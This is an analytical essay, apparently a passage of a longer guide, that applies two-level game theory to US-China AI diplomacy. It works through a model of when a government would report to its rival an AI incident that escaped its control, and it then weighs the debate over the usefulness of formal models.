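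Theorists disagree about how often the tactic should work. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, notes that a smaller win-set can rule out good outcomes for the negotiator as well as bad ones. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) reports that Milner and Rosendorff found that the conjecture holds only under quite limited conditions, while Clark and Duchesne, using different assumptions about what the sides know, found that it holds more widely. These models usually constrain only one side. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, constrains both and finds that a version of the conjecture still holds when one side's constraint is much tighter than the other's.

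Humphreys changes another common assumption, that ratifiers vote once on a final offer. In his model, they can reject a deal that they prefer to the status quo because they expect a better one. Having to satisfy such a ratifier helps a negotiator even if every possible deal is better than none, except in extreme cases where negotiators are very impatient and the stakes are hard to divide. In Humphreys's model, a legislature so frightened of an AI race that it would prefer almost any agreement to none can still help its negotiator if it can tolerate delay.

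The historical evidence is mixed. Clark and colleagues argue that the European Union often did well in trade talks with the United States because its negotiators had so little freedom. They note that the European Community came out ahead of the United States in the Kennedy Round in the 1960s, when it had only six members and depended on American military protection. A theory based on economic and military strength would predict the opposite.

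*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven case studies, on subjects including nuclear missiles in Europe and the Camp David talks. In the concluding chapter, Peter Evans found that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands and seldom gained much when they did. Such attempts may fail because the other side can see that the leader helped create the constraint. A constraint that already exists, like the European Union's need to satisfy all its members, is harder to dismiss as a bluff. This difference may reconcile the two findings, though trade talks between allies are a weak guide to AI negotiations between rivals.

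### Side payments and linkage

A negotiator whose win-set is too small can try to enlarge it with side payments, which are benefits offered in exchange for support. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects to win their votes for the Panama Canal treaties. Putnam stresses that a side payment should go to people who might change their minds. A concession worth billions to a country's economy may achieve nothing at Level II if it benefits only people who already support the deal.

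A foreign government can supply the benefit that wins over domestic opponents of a deal. Suppose most legislators oppose a limit on AI, but some of them would accept it in return for more exports from their states. They cannot strike that bargain among themselves, because another country controls access to its markets. A negotiator who gets that access as part of the deal can turn minority support for the limit into a majority without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, and it was essential to the Bonn agreement.

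The September summit between Trump and Xi included some elements of such a deal. The AI dialogue was part of a package that also included progress towards lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a working group on barriers to farm trade, according to InfoCom's *The US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents* (2026, in Greek). Farm-state senators who care little about AI might support a package that increased their states' exports to China. But nothing suggests that either government made its trade concessions conditional on AI. Agreeing to talk about AI, unlike accepting a binding limit, required so little of the two governments that they didn't need trade concessions to win domestic support for it.

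Linkage can also make an agreement more fragile. If a limit on AI depends on tariff cuts to keep its majority, a dispute over soya beans could end the limit.

Foreign pressure can also change opinion at home, an effect Putnam calls reverberation. At Bonn it helped, because the pressure came from allies. He thinks pressure from an adversary is more likely to cause a backlash. Chinese calls for a slowdown could therefore weaken Americans who want one, since opponents could accuse them of serving Beijing's interests. American calls for a slowdown may likewise weaken supporters of one in Beijing.

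### The American win-set

The United States can make an agreement in several ways, and each has a different win-set.

| Form | Whose approval it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | 34 senators can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | Congress may try to change the terms |
| Executive agreement | The president | A later president can abandon it |
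| Voluntary accord with companies | The president and each company that signs | Nobody can make a company keep it |

The types of international agreement that are easiest to approve at home are usually also the easiest to abandon. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Chinese officials may therefore place less value on a US executive agreement on AI, since a later president could abandon it too.

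The choice of forms also weakens the Schelling tactic. An American negotiator who says that the Senate would never accept a stricter limit has to explain why the president can't sign an executive agreement instead. The tactic works best when the deal requires something only Congress can provide, such as a new legal power to stop companies from training large models.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it needed no vote in Congress, and the signatories could accept it easily because it doesn't limit their computing power or pace of development. It could still make a stricter agreement easier to reach, since the external auditors it calls for could later help verify compliance with a limit. But Beijing has little reason to treat the accord as a promise about how fast American AI will develop.

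State laws complicate matters because states can add their own duties. California's 2025 law already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office, though not to the federal government. State laws may also enlarge the federal win-set. A national reporting rule is a smaller concession for companies that already have to report to California, and they may prefer one national rule to several different state ones.

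Lobbying makes the effective win-set smaller than opinion polls suggest. Putnam expects the people with the most at stake to have the most influence over ratification. A limit on AI would cost a few developers, chipmakers and investors a lot, while its benefits would be spread thinly across everyone else. However, the companies don't all want the same thing. Anthropic would like the law to impose the waiting period that Amodei proposed, while Nvidia has more to gain from selling chips to China than from any limit on them.

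Chinese developers want to buy the chips that Nvidia wants to sell, so a deal that relaxed chip controls in return for limits on AI would have supporters and opponents in both countries. Putnam calls such conflicts heterogeneous, because constituents disagree about which direction a deal should take and not only about how hard to bargain. The split between Lutnick and Bessent over chip sales is an example.

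### When the leader is the obstacle

Putnam points out that chief negotiators have their own preferences and can refuse a deal they dislike, even if it would win approval at home. In 1919, perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson rejected them, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

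Trump may currently be a tighter constraint on an AI agreement than the Senate. He has said he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, VOA reports. Before the September summit, he opposed new rules that might slow AI down but said the authorities could step in if necessary, according to Arab 48's *Washington and Beijing open a channel for "super intelligence" incidents* (2026, in Arabic). That qualification leaves him some room to change course after an accident.

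Voters may be readier for restraint than the president is, if the midterm results are any guide. Putnam's theory implies that this would help China, because a president who would lose support by rejecting a popular agreement is in a weak bargaining position. But voters who oppose a data centre nearby do not necessarily support a deal with Beijing. They might well want American companies to slow down and still punish a president who appeared to let China catch up.

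Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship currently allows. If so, in Putnam's terms, the two win-sets overlap only at very low levels of strictness. McGuire could be right, but the summit is weak evidence of where the limits are, because neither government is known to have offered anything stricter and met resistance at home.

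### China's domestic table

Authoritarian governments also have a Level II. Putnam says ratification need not be democratic, citing Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but it is unlikely to reject one that Xi supports. The approval that matters probably comes earlier, from party leaders, the armed forces and the ministries responsible for security, trade and technology.

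These groups probably have different interests. Developers such as Moonshot depend on foreign computing power and would benefit from looser American controls. Chinese chipmakers benefit from the controls, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from them. The armed forces may resist inspections that would expose their systems. An exchange of chips for restraint could therefore be as divisive in Beijing as in Washington.

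Xi's authority probably makes China's win-set larger and the risk of involuntary defection smaller. It also makes Chinese negotiators less believable when they say that opposition at home prevents them from accepting a deal. Putnam thinks this claim is generally less believable from representatives of an entrenched dictatorship than from those of a democracy.

Outsiders know little about the debates inside the Chinese government, so all of this is uncertain. At Bonn, even allied governments usually misjudged each other's domestic politics. Washington and Beijing could easily do worse. They might abandon a deal that both could have ratified, or sign one that neither could carry out.

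The United States and China used different names for their AI dialogue, which shows how governments present the same deal to different audiences. Trump could tell his supporters that China had accepted the term "super intelligence", while Beijing kept the term "AI" in the version for its own public.

Such differences are harmless while the two governments are only talking. Putnam thinks constituents will tolerate some difference between what a leader says abroad and at home, but in the end oil prices either rise or they don't. Similarly, under a limit on AI, a training run either goes ahead or stops. If the two texts of an agreement used different words for what the limit covered, each government could describe a different deal at home, and they would start to disagree once they had to decide whether the limit covered a borderline model.

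Bessent also had to explain the dialogue at home. In November, he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the work had begun at Trump's direction, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Naming the president probably discouraged Republicans from attacking the talks and showed Beijing that the talks had the support of the person who could deliver an agreement.

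### Companies as two-level players

A chief executive who negotiates a pause with rival companies or the government also has to win approval at home. The board may need to agree, investors have to keep providing money, and employees have to stop the work covered by the pause. Investors in a company that is far behind may prefer a pause, while those who have just paid a high price for shares in the leading company may not.

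Suppose two companies discuss how long to wait before using a new model in their own research. One chief executive's board would accept up to 30 days, and the other's employees would regard anything under 45 as a sham and might leave. Both executives could want an agreement and still find no waiting period that the board and the employees would both accept. A law that applied to both companies might help, because the board's limit probably reflects its fear that rivals won't wait as long. Without that fear, the board might accept 60 days.

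Companies can also use tied hands as a bargaining tactic. An executive who tells regulators that investors would never tolerate a delay is making Schelling's argument, and regulators should ask whether the investors have said so. Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more believable constraint on the decisions the company has handed over to it. Employees can push for safety or for speed. Amodei thinks good safety practices help attract recruits, but staff who own shares have a reason to want the next model released on time.

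Involuntary defection can also happen inside a company. thezvi thinks OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fall short of what Altman promised. If so, Altman may never have intended to go further, or lawyers and managers protecting trade secrets may have stopped him. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right from the contracts alone, and Putnam warns that a negotiator who has changed his mind has an incentive to blame the people at home.

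An international limit on AI would need approval at several levels. The US administration would negotiate with Beijing, then with Congress and the AI companies, whose executives would have to persuade their boards and staff. If the agreement needed four approvals, each with an independent 80% chance, it would have a 41% chance of passing. The chances are not really independent, since a frightening accident could persuade all the parties at once, as could a promise from the other side that they all believed.

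## Modelling a real negotiation: a worked case and common mistakes

Washington and Beijing had frightening accidents in mind when they announced their incident channel in September 2026. The arrangement is small enough to model in full. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) covered the channel in one sentence and did not mention what either side must report. In November, Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

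One question specific enough to model is whether a government would warn its rival if an AI system built in its own country escaped control and began breaking into the rival's computers. "Will the channel work?" is too vague. Triolo told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger for a warning.

### Choosing the players

A is the government of the country where the system was built, and B is the government whose computers the system is attacking. The modeller can add the company that built the system once the simple version works.

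Beginners often forget that officials within a government can have different interests. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue because they already lead the trade talks. An official negotiating tariffs may be more reluctant to admit to an accident than one responsible for cyber defence. The armed forces may also have their own line of communication, since ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

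Accounts differ on how united the American side is. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that divisions within the administration are driving the latest chip curbs and that Beijing should negotiate with the administration's friendlier members, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Bessent told CNBC that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Treating a government as one player is reasonable if its officials would all make the same choice. That is doubtful here, so the assumption needs checking later.

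### Who moves first, and who knows what

The events happen in this order:

1. A learns that the system has escaped, and either warns B or stays silent.
2. If A warns B, B either helps to contain the system or exploits the warning.
3. If A stays silent, B traces the break-in to A's country with probability m. B then takes it for a deliberate attack and retaliates.

Exploiting a warning could mean publicising it to embarrass A or using it to justify sanctions. Beijing, for example, might fear that Washington would use a warning to argue for tighter chip controls.

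At the start, only A knows what happened. Admitting to an accident is embarrassing, but A's warning is evidence of good faith only if a government that had launched the attack on purpose would lose by giving the same warning. Suppose the embarrassment lowers a government's payoff by 30 and avoiding retaliation raises it by 60. A government that had attacked on purpose would then gain by calling it an accident. Handing over the system's activity logs would be better evidence, provided B could check that they were genuine. This problem doesn't arise in the simple model, where B always believes the warning.

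### Ranking the outcomes before giving them numbers

Suppose A ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

- A stays silent and B never traces the break-in.
- A warns B, and B helps.
- A warns B, and B exploits the warning.
- A stays silent and B traces the break-in.

B would most like to receive a warning and exploit it, because it then gets the technical information and a political advantage. Its second choice is to receive a warning and help. Without a warning, B would rather trace the break-in than never learn where it came from.

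The order of the outcomes is easier to defend than any particular numbers, but A's choice involves a gamble, so the model needs numbers too. Binmore's *Game Theory* explains John von Neumann's method for choosing them. The best outcome scores 100 and the worst scores 0. Any other outcome's score is the percentage chance of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, that A would consider just as good. If A is indifferent between warning a helpful B and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of successful concealment and a 30% chance of B tracing the break-in, then warning a helpful B scores 70.

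| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A warns, B helps | 70 | 80 |
| A warns, B exploits | 30 | 100 |
| A is silent, B traces the break-in | 0 | 20 |
| A is silent, B never traces it | 100 | 0 |

The 70 describes only which gambles A would accept. It is not a sum of money or a measure of happiness, though Binmore says that people who see it isn't money often naively substitute happiness.

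It also does not imply that A is selfish. *Rational choice and selfishness* (2013), a post on a political science blog, agrees with a critic of rational choice theory that the theory makes no particular assumption about what people want. If A's leaders care about patients in B's hospitals, the 70 already reflects that concern, so a modeller who adds a bonus for compassion counts it twice.

Modellers can also easily choose payoffs that lead to the conclusion they want. Someone who wants the channel to succeed could replace the 70 with 95, and A would then warn a helpful B in almost any circumstances. It is fairer to settle on the numbers before solving the game, then report how far each could change without altering the answer. Katzke and Futerman's case for an assurance game, for example, looked much weaker once the payoff from racing alone rose from 2 to 9.9.

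### Finding the equilibria

We can solve the game backwards from B's last decision. After a warning, B gets 100 by exploiting the warning and 80 by helping, so B exploits it. A therefore expects 30 from warning B. Silence is worth 100(1 − m) to A, which is 50 if B has an even chance of tracing the break-in, so A stays silent. B then expects 10. If A had warned and B had helped, A would have got 70 and B 80.

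Game theorists call this a trust game. A beginner might mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma because both sides end up worse off than they could have been, but in a prisoner's dilemma A would stay silent whatever B did. Here A would warn B if it could count on help, since it would get 70 instead of 50, so only B's behaviour has to change. If the two governments agreed never to use a warning as grounds for sanctions, and breaking that rule lowered B's payoff by more than 20, B would help and A would warn.

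Binmore describes a related misunderstanding among critics, who believe that game theory treats everything as pure conflict and so think only a crazed military strategist would apply it to real life. He replies that theorists study games of pure conflict and games of pure coordination to examine two sides of human behaviour separately. Most real situations, including this one, combine the two.

Now suppose there is an incident in every round instead of only one, always starting in A's country, and A never warns B again after B exploits a warning. B can get 80 in every round by helping, or 100 once by exploiting a warning and then an average of 10 per round. Helping is better if B's discount factor is at least 20/90, or about 0.22, so even a fairly impatient B would help.

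### What an equilibrium does not tell you

The repeated game also has an equilibrium in which A never warns B because it expects B to exploit any warning. We cannot predict from the model alone which equilibrium the governments will reach.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni goes further and argues that researchers shouldn't assume players will reach an equilibrium at all. Players usually need accurate expectations of each other's choices to reach one, and past behaviour may not provide them if the stakes were lower or the circumstances were different. His essay is about bargaining between advanced AI systems that can commit themselves in complicated ways, but his point also applies to two governments using a channel for the first time.

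He recommends asking what each player could plausibly believe about the other. Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will help. Warning B is worth 70q + 30(1 − q) to A, so A does best to warn when

q ≥ (70 − 100m)/40.

If m is 0.5, A has to think B is at least 50% likely to help. If m is 0.6, 25% is enough. Before the first incident, A can judge how likely B is to help only from B's behaviour elsewhere, such as whether B has used confidential information from the trade talks against A.

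DiGiovanni also warns against explanations such as "Bob doesn't want to be exploited", which leave out what Bob expects to happen if he acts differently. "Beijing won't want to look weak" has the same problem unless the modeller can say who would think less of Beijing and what they would do as a result.

Another mistake is to read an equilibrium as a recommendation. The one-shot game shows why A might hide dangerous accidents, and therefore which incentives the two governments would have to change, but it doesn't show that A ought to hide them.

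### Which incidents count

The model assumes that both governments recognise a serious incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access, would cover many more cases.

Suppose A wants to report only incidents that cause more than $100 million in damage, and B wants the threshold at $10 million. The midpoint, $55 million, may seem fair, but it isn't focal, because nobody would think of it without first knowing both demands, and either side could move it by making a more extreme demand. "Any break-in to a government computer" is easier to recognise and apply during an emergency. But it might be unfair, since the country using more autonomous agents would have to file more reports. Being focal and being fair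 are separate properties, though negotiators can try to find a line that is both.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The first row of the table below assumes that incidents recur, B helps, and m is 0.5. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Change | Silence is worth | Warning is worth | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 | Warns |
| There will be only one incident, so B exploits the warning | 50 | 30 | Stays silent |
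| A warning exposes valuable secrets, so B's help is worth less to A | 50 | 45 | Stays silent |
| B is more likely to trace a break-in (m = 0.8) | 20 | 70 | Warns |
| B is less likely to trace a break-in (m = 0.2) | 80 | 70 | Stays silent |
| The incident also threatens A | 30 | 100 | Warns |

The answer reverses in the fifth row, even though B always helps. A prefers an 80% chance of concealing successfully, and B cannot change this by threatening to close the channel, because A doesn't want to use it.

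A realistic value of m is hard to know. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so outsiders learn of some incidents. But reported incidents are a biased sample, because those that nobody traced don't appear in the news.

The last row might describe a different kind of threat, such as a pathogen that terrorists designed with a model's help. Bessent has said that future talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Staying silent about such a pathogen would put A's own population at risk, so the row gives 100 to a warning that brings help and 60 to successful concealment. A would then warn a helpful B even if B had no chance of tracing the source.

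If m stays at 0.2 but half of the incidents start in each country, each government averages 75 per incident when both warn and help, and 42 when neither does. A government gains 10 by concealing an incident, but its rival has a one-in-five chance of finding out and ending the arrangement. A now warns B to get B's warnings in return, and honest warnings are stable if both governments have a discount factor of at least about 0.60.

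This works only if each side sends roughly as many warnings as it receives. If nine out of ten incidents started in A's country, A would be better off without the channel, however patient A was. American companies run many of the most capable agents, so Washington might end up in A's position.

Finally, we add the companies to the model. Suppose they report half of their incidents to A's government, which conceals a fifth of the cases it knows about. B then receives 40 warnings for every 100 incidents. A's government knew of only 10 of the 60 incidents that B doesn't hear about. If B closed the channel whenever it traced an incident that A hadn't reported, it would usually be punishing A's government for not reporting something it didn't know about.

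A law that raised company reports to 90% would change this. A's government would conceal 18 incidents and not know about 10, so about 64% of its silences would be deliberate. B would get 72 warnings instead of 40, and it would also have better grounds for suspicion when it didn't get one. (This assumes that B is equally likely to trace either kind of incident.)

### Which of the four authors matters most here

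Schelling would ask which incidents both governments could recognise as serious, and Putnam would ask whether companies and officials at home would let them keep their promise. Binmore would ask whether each side gains enough from future warnings to keep the arrangement going. Fearon would ask why a government that knows about an accident doesn't tell the other.

Fearon's question matters most here because the two governments are exchanging information that each may have a reason to hide. Lowering the chance of discovery from 50% to 20% reversed the result when incidents started in one country. By contrast, B's patience hardly mattered in the first repeated game, because a discount factor of 0.22 was enough.

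Putnam's question is almost as important, because a government can't pass on what its companies haven't reported. But a reporting law would not be enough, since a well-informed government could still keep quiet. Binmore's approach suggests fixing this by making the warnings reciprocal. For a cap on training, the order of importance would probably be different, and the fear that one side would later break the deal could matter more than anything hidden today.

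### The case against formal models

Political scientists argued at length about the value of such models at the end of the 1990s. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, Walt (1999) proposed that rational choice theory should be precise, logically consistent, original and empirically valid. He applied these standards to several prominent formal works on security and concluded that the works generally offered few new insights. *Rational Choice and Security Studies* (Brown, Coté and colleagues, 2000) reprints his article with replies and summarises his further charges that formal work lacks empirical support and has contributed little to the analysis of important contemporary security problems.

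The incident model lacks empirical support. Its payoffs are invented, and there is no obvious way to measure the real ones. Binmore says game theorists should observe what people choose when they aren't interacting with anyone, and use this to predict how they will behave in a game. But governments make few important decisions in isolation. An analyst could instead infer A's payoffs from its silence, but saying that A stayed silent because it valued silence more only restates that A stayed silent.

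The assumption of rationality is another weakness. Binmore accepts that game theory works only when people play rationally, but he adds that competition can produce rational behaviour without much thought, because markets ruin badly run companies and natural selection eliminates animals that behave badly enough. This defence is less convincing for great powers, which usually survive their serious mistakes.

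There are also too few comparable cases. Binmore's best evidence that game theory works comes from auctions of radio frequencies for mobile phones. Game theorists designed an American auction that raised $20 billion, more than twice the conventional forecast, and Binmore was responsible for a British one that raised $35 billion. In an auction, the organisers write the rules, the state enforces them and the bidders compete for something with a price. Even with these advantages, Binmore calls auction design as much an art as a science. An agreement between Washington and Beijing has none of them. Neither government has published any record of using the incident channel.

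Some scepticism comes from within game theory. Ariel Rubinstein, who developed the alternating-offers model, compares economic models to fables in his book *Economic Fables* (2012). A fable can make people think differently about a situation, but nobody expects it to predict events or give precise advice.

### The case for them

Walt's critics mostly defended formal models as a way to check arguments. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow replied that logical consistency is the first test of a theory because it is necessary, though not sufficient, for explaining international politics. Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, argued that formal models give the strongest protection against bad reasoning, and criticised Walt for seeming to tolerate inconsistency. Martin (1999), in *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, added that formal models help researchers develop coherent sets of ideas. She also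 examined six leading security journals from 1994 to 1998 and found no reason to fear that formal theory would take over the field.

These replies are convincing about consistency but do not supply the missing evidence. A model can be perfectly consistent and have the wrong payoffs.

Still, writing down assumptions makes them easier to challenge. An informal argument also depends on assumptions about tracing and payoffs, but its author may not notice them. For example, someone who says the incident channel will work because "nobody wants a misunderstanding" hasn't explained why a government would admit to an accident it could hide. With the payoffs above, a one-way channel works only if B can trace at least 30% of concealed incidents. That figure depends on invented numbers, but governments can investigate how often tracing succeeds by running exercises in which their experts try to identify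 the source of a simulated attack.

Rubinstein's comparison seems fair for most of the game-theoretic models of AI discussed so far. They are useful for identifying which facts an argument depends on, but much less useful for estimating the chance that a particular agreement will succeed.

### What to read, and in what order

| Read | For | What is hard |
|---|---|---|
| *Game Theory*, chapters 1, 4, 5 and 9 | Payoffs, conventions, reciprocity and bargaining | It has no algebra, but readers have to stop thinking of payoffs as feelings or money |
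| Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, chapters 2 and 3 | Commitment and focal points | The examples date from the 1950s, and later chapters use many symbols without reminding readers what they stand for |
| Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" | Hidden information and commitment problems | Differences in information aren't enough to explain war, because each side must also have a reason not to share what it knows |
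| Putnam's "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" | Approval at home | Readers need some patience with the economic politics of the 1970s |
| Binmore's *Natural Justice* | Self-enforcing agreements and fairness | He combines repeated games with evolution and moral philosophy |
| Abraham and colleagues, then Fudenberg and Koh | Models of AI races | The RAND model needs only basic probability, but the model of two firms uses continuous time and is much harder |
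| Walt and the replies | The limits of formal theory | The dispute makes more sense to someone who has already worked through a formal argument |

Fearon's article deserves the most careful reading. Even DiGiovanni, who distrusts explanations based on equilibrium, cites it as a good example of explaining conflict through the risks and rewards each side faces.

Different authors use the same letters for different payoffs, so it helps to write out the four outcomes in words before comparing two papers.

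The word "commitment" can also mislead. In some models, a player commits simply by choosing a strategy first and letting the other see it, and is then assumed to stick to it. In the inspection game, for example, A did better by committing to inspect slightly more than half the time. But once B had decided to comply, A would have saved money by skipping the inspection. Readers of Fearon will ask what would stop A from doing so, and a model that assumes commitment doesn't explain that.
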